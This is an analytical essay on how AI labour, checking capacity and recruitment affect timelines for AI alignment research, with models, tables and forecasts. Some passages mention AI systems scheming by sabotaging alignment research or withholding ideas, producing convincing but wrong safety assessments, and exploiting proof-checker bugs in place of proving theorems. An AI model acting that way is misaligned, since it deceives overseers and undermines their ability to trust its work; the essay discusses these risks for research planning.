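The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

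METR estimates that Anthropic's model improvement has sped up by a factor of about 2, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

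METR measured how fast the models improve, whereas the two-workforce formula needs the amount of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates one from the other in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If better software alone is to double the overall rate of improvement, software has to advance two to three times as fast.
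2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If it rises with the square root of each, then doubling or tripling it through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. If alignment research received a tenfold uplift, the standard example would reach the 100,000 target in 5.7 years, because multiplying output by ten has the same effect as dividing the target by ten. Faster work would also shorten the time needed for research steps that have to happen in order, which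 recruitment can't do.

Other analysts think AI's contribution is smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The paper uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 times compute^0.45. Doubling progress would then take about three and a half times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubled. This means AI labour will contribute less to alignment than its quantity suggests unless alignment researchers also get more computing power.

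Amdahl's law applies here too. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR worked out that if work other than coding takes half of everyone's time, even infinitely fast coding can at most double output.

METR's figure is good evidence that AI already does a substantial amount of research. It is weak evidence for any particular number of researcher-equivalents in alignment, because it comes from one company's work on capabilities, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

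### Does AI work count towards the target?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems may have to do part of alignment research. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI could soon speed up the development of more capable AI enormously. If making the more capable systems safe still depended on human labour, there would probably not be enough time, unless the problem needed little work or developers slowed down a great deal.

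Carlsmith now thinks people only need to develop AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, since those systems can then help with the rest. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people to solve it by themselves, which he now considers the wrong question. He expects building such systems to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, though others dispute this.

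If people must do some of the research before anyone can trust AI work, the formula has two stages. When the first stage is 10,000 of the 100,000 researcher-years and AI capacity keeps tripling in the meantime, the first stage takes 5.7 years and the second less than one, so the field finishes after 6.6 years. If the first stage needs 20,000 researcher-years, the field finishes after 8.5 years, less than a month after AI work becomes trustworthy. The completion date then depends almost entirely on when the first stage ends, so the growth of the human workforce matters again.

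The AI Security Institute is more pessimistic about the second stage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them were trying to deceive. Alignment includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. Developers who believed the assessment might then release a misaligned system.

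Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected mistakes by AI systems to be worse than those by people. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the errors those reviewers are least likely to catch. These errors may not look like human ones, and some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Even correct results can lead to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them badly.

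Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is hard to check, but is more optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods can test, because science has a good record of evaluating such work. Carlsmith would use the results to find better ways of checking the rest. The record is much poorer for conceptual research, which people can evaluate mostly by thinking about it. An AI system might also scheme, meaning that it deliberately sabotages its research or withholds good ideas.

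The two sides therefore agree that AI work on measurable problems can count toward the target. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for choosing such problems. They disagree about how much of the target is work that is hard to check, and whether AI can help check it. If people had to supply half of the 100,000 researcher-years, they would need 12.7 years, only three and a half fewer than without AI.

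A simple model counts AI work only after a person has checked it. Suppose one person, working full time, can check v researcher-years of AI work in a year. At first there is little to check, and people spend most of their time on their own research. Once AI systems produce more than v researcher-years per person each year, everyone checks full time, and useful output is v times the human headcount. From then on, output grows only as fast as the human workforce, however many agents are running.

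| AI work one person can check in a year | Time to reach 100,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year or less | 16.2 years |
| 2 researcher-years | 12.8 years |
| 5 researcher-years | 9.1 years |
| 10 researcher-years | 7.3 years |
| No limit | 6.3 years |

If checking AI work takes as long as doing it, AI saves no time. With a limit of five researcher-years, the field needs 22 years if its headcount stays flat, 9.1 years if it grows 20% a year and 6.4 years if it grows 50% a year. Recruiting hardly matters when AI work needs no checking, but with this limit it could again save more than a decade.

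For the problems that agents have tackled so far, v is probably well above one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to find those solutions themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, since agents may then produce ideas that are very hard to verify. Better tools could raise v. AI systems can also help people check other AI systems' work, but Carlsmith considers it an open question how much they can help.

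The table assumes that checking catches every error, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Suppose instead that nobody limits AI work and half of it is worthless, but nobody notices. After 6.3 years the field believes it has done 100,000 researcher-years of work, when it has done about 56,000. Making up the difference would take only seven more months, but in those months a developer might release an unaligned superintelligence. The formula can count bad work as zero, but it can't represent the harm done when that work makes people wrongly confident.

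### Mathematical proofs and targets in human years

A target set in years of human work can be a poor predictor of what AI will do, as a case from mathematics shows. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof took months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance. Versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only computer code.

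One person writing a page per working day would need about a thousand years just to write that much. A human proof would surely have been shorter, and nobody can say how many researcher-years it would have taken to find. But anyone who had estimated that number and divided it by the number of working number theorists would have predicted that the proof would arrive far later than it did.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, had been settled a month earlier. Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from October 2026. P versus NP was still open in early December. All three problems had resisted excellent mathematicians for decades, and their difficulty for people gave little indication of which would be solved first. The exchange rate between AI and human work can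 therefore differ enormously between problems, and may become clear only after AI has solved the problem.

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof so quickly because Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. The proof has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked its logic. In the checking model, v was practically unlimited for this proof, even though no human had understood the argument.

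Even this kind of checking took preparation. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but wrote a checker with its own proof of correctness. The communities used it on the Riemann proof.

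Most alignment claims can't be checked this way. Software can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure the statement means what they intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already written and vetted a formal version. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to act as people intend, so a proof checker has nothing to check a proof against. Researchers can prove narrower claims, for example that a piece of software can't leak a password, and AI may soon do a large amount of that work. Whether such proofs make a superintelligence safe depends on whether someone has chosen the right claims to prove.

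## What does this arithmetic say about acting now or later?

Someone who wants alignment finished sooner can do research or recruit other people to do it. In the standard example, with a target of 100,000 researcher-years, one extra researcher-year of direct work brings completion forward by about 27 minutes. It doesn't matter which year the work is done in, because it leaves one researcher-year less for the final workforce of 19,200 people to do.

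If hiring one extra researcher today raises headcount by the same proportion from then on, it brings completion forward by about 1.9 days, 100 times as much as one extra researcher-year would. The field has one more person now and 19 more at completion than it otherwise would, which adds 100 researcher-years in total. A recruit who arrives in five years adds only 37 researcher-years by the completion date, and one who arrives in ten years adds 12.

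This relies on the strong assumption that recruits compound. The new researcher has to bring in others at the same rate as everyone else, those people have to do the same, and none of them can take a job that somebody else would have filled. A recruit who works until the target is reached but brings in nobody else adds 16 researcher-years and saves about seven hours.

There may be fewer jobs than candidates. The forum post *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. A technical field of 600 to 1,200 people growing 21% to 38% a year adds only about 130 to 460 researchers in a year, so one more graduate may mostly add competition for jobs. Someone who can lead a team or start an organisation creates jobs for other researchers, so their contribution comes closer to compounding.

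AI labour also reduces the advantage of recruiting. If AI work triples every year and cuts the time to completion to 6.3 years, the effect of a recruit has less time to compound and is worth about 12 researcher-years of direct work instead of 100.

### Ord's case for growth first

Ord gave a similar figure in 2014, writing that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected growth to slow once the people easiest to reach had joined. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

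He thought two other kinds of work were worth more if done early. One is self-improvement, such as education or making an organisation run better, which people can benefit from for longer if they do it early. The other is course-setting, or working out what the field should be doing and redirecting it.

In a growing field, delay reduces the value of course-setting less than the value of recruitment. Suppose one person's analysis makes all later research 1% more useful. If done today, it would bring the standard example's date forward by 19 days. If done ten years from now, when 72% of the work would still remain, it would bring the date forward by 14 days. The value of recruiting someone falls by almost nine tenths over the same ten years.

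Direct research, by contrast, is worth more if done later. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly and later researchers would have better tools. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic credibility to attract other researchers.

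Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and leading AI researchers had given 2050. He therefore recommended more growth, self-improvement and course-setting over the next decade, and more direct research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, the field would now be moving towards direct research.

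### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows when the deadline is. If advanced AI comes early, a growing field will have done much less work by then, so each additional piece of work will matter more if returns diminish. Also, only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Ord accepted the argument in a note at the end of his essay.

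Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving soon (S), within 20 years, with work aimed at its arriving later (L), in the 50 years after that. His model of direct work multiplies three ratios:

value of S work/value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the deadline. The last ratio is inverted because one more unit of work has a chance of success proportional to 1/r, given the even spread of belief over orders of magnitude.

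In the standard example, total effort is 15 times as large after 20 years as after five. An extra researcher-year now is therefore 15 times as likely to make the difference with a five-year deadline as with a 20-year one. Assuming the work is equally relevant to both, that year is better spent preparing for the five-year deadline unless the 20-year deadline is more than 15 times as probable.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates of each ratio:

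| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3 (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), so direct work aimed at early AI comes out about three times as valuable.

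His other model counts only growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that anyone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher for ever. Under the even spread, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so r drops out. What matters is how much one unit of work adds to the total so far, h, in percentage terms:

value of S work/value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

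The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so considering growth alone, work aimed at later AI is worth about 50% more than work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only the weak conclusion that the field should pay more attention to early AI. The estimates vary too much to support a firmer conclusion. In the direct-work model, the product of the lowest three is 0.12 and the product of the highest three is 153.

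The probabilities are the most outdated inputs. "Soon" meant by 2035, and a ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of arrival by then and an 82% chance of arrival later. Many forecasters now consider arrival by 2035 likely. If the two periods were equally probable and the other medians still held, direct work on early AI would be 15 times as valuable, and even the growth model would favour early AI by three to one.

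Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. With five years as the boundary between "soon" and "later", the ratio of their probabilities is 0.25. Suppose "soon" means three years away and "later" means 15. At 20% growth, total effort is then 8.9 times as large by the later date. With the same median for relevance as before, direct work aimed at the early date is again worth about three times as much as direct work aimed at the later one. Work to grow the field is worth four times as much when aimed at the later date, if past work is equally useful for both. The two dates are illustrative, but the new forecast doesn't change which date is favored for each kind of work.

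### Recruiting before a deadline

Recruiting is worthwhile only if there is time for it to compound. At 20% growth, cumulative effort rises only 1.4-fold in two years but 6.2-fold in ten. The table shows how much work one recruit adds before a deadline, including the work of anyone the recruit brings in.

| Years to the deadline | Recruit starts now | Recruit starts after two years of training |
|---|---|---|
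| 2 | 2.4 researcher-years | None |
| 5 | 8.2 researcher-years | 4.0 researcher-years |
| 10 | 28.5 researcher-years | 18.1 researcher-years |

With a five-year deadline and two years of training, recruiting beats direct work if finding and training each person takes less than four years of other people's time. With a two-year deadline, only people who can start almost immediately are worth recruiting.

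*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a forum post from early 2025, drew much the same conclusion. It argued that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do almost all remote jobs. It advised student groups to focus on people who could contribute within two to three years, and told organisers who already did valuable research not to give it up for recruiting. But it advised groups to train successors in case AI took longer to reach that point.

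In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that many people now joining safety organisations as researchers or policy staff would achieve more by recruiting and training others. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of work, so the view is not neutral. In a 2023 survey by the team, 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation it funded among the four main influences on their careers. However, the team found some respondents through those same organisations, and people may have named its grantees because they knew who was asking.

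When asked about short timelines, Bergal said that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work in less than a year. If that is typical, recruiting can be worthwhile even with a two-year deadline. Another commenter, who expected AI to match top experts in 2028, thought that perhaps half of the people starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Others said that newcomers can still contribute to policy and public understanding. That work may be valuable, but it doesn't add researcher-years.

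According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot Impact has seven staff, and nearly 1,000 people who took its courses now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added roughly 100 careers since 2021. Seven people working for five years is 35 staff-years, so each one produced about three recruits. With five years left and two spent on training, each recruit would work for three years, so the three would add nine researcher-years if they all did research.

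The result depends on the assumed 10%. If the true figure is 1%, each staff-year adds 1.2 researcher-years, hardly more than direct work would. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also close to McAleese's count of 1,100 for the whole field in 2025. Either his count missed many people, or BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, including many who would have joined anyway.

In his newer essay, Ord argues that people already working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. He once decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have much effect. If there is a one in five chance that AI arrives first, the book still has 80% of its expected value. His other example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. It has grown from two founders to more than 10,000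 members, an average of about 65% a year. This growth is exceptional, and people who pledge money are easier to add than researchers, who need salaries and supervision.

But Ord agrees with Cotton-Barratt that direct work is more valuable while few others are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of a long project finishing too late. A commenter replying to his essay on the forum page *Broad timelines* goes further and says most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and also argues that work aimed at an early deadline usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late deadline is less useful if AI comes early.

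Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives different advice to experienced researchers and donors. Experienced researchers who can start now probably achieve most by preparing for AI that automates its own research by about 2027. Donors should prepare for dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. This fits the table, because an experienced researcher gives up little by not recruiting if the deadline is near, while money can pay for training that takes years to produce results.

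A near deadline is a reason to spend money faster. In Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model, a donor who thinks alignment is hard should spend about 35% of the available money each year if the median date for artificial general intelligence is 2030, and about 5% if it is 2050. Under the model, saving for a late arrival is rarely the best choice when an early one is more likely.

### The growth of capabilities research

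Alignment competes for recruits with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count suggested that capabilities research was growing 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. They noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine-learning papers had doubled every two years. Those trends work out to about 78% and 41% a year.

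Company headcounts are evidence of fast growth, but they include many people who do no research. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts Google DeepMind at about 6,700 employees in 2025, growing 40% a year. According to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in 2026 while expanding its sales to businesses.

If both fields grow steadily, the ratio of capabilities research to alignment research rises by the same percentage each year whether it is measured in cumulative effort or headcount. With alignment growing 21% a year, the ratio doubles every 9.7 years if capabilities research grows 30% a year, and every 4.8 years if it grows 40%. The next table assumes ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher today, a round number chosen for illustration.

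| Growth of capabilities research | Ratio of cumulative efforts now | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 30% | 7.3 to 1 | 10.4 to 1 | 14.9 to 1 |
| 40% | 5.7 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 | 24.4 to 1 |

The ratio starts lower when capabilities research grows faster because a fast-growing field has done less work relative to its current size. The gap between the two growth rates is uncertain. If alignment is growing 38% a year, the top of the estimated range, the ratio might hardly change.

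Alignment could still finish in time even if the ratio rises, because the two fields have different targets. If alignment research is 10% done and grows 21% a year, it needs 12.1 more years. Capabilities research growing 30% a year would take at least that long only if it were no more than 4% of the way to dangerous AI today, or no more than 2% if it grew 40% a year. Figures that low are hard to believe, because AI systems already do a substantial part of their developers' research. Without a slowdown in capabilities research, alignment would have to be more than 10% done already, or speed up a great deal, to finish in time.

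Some people who train in alignment go on to work on capabilities. In the comments on Bergal's post, someone from MATS reported that for every eight alumni employed in safety, one works on capabilities. Another commenter gave a much more pessimistic example, in which a programme adds 500 people to a safety field of 1,000 and another 500 to a capabilities field of 10,000. If capabilities research is halfway to its target and growing 30% a year, the extra 500 people bring its completion forward by about a month, but alignment researchers still do 43% more work before then.

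That calculation treats everyone who moves to capabilities as an average researcher. A third commenter argued that concern about AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, recruitment has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal disagreed, saying that without the same movement the world would be less prepared for these risks, and that new recruits add little to an industry that already has so much money and talent.
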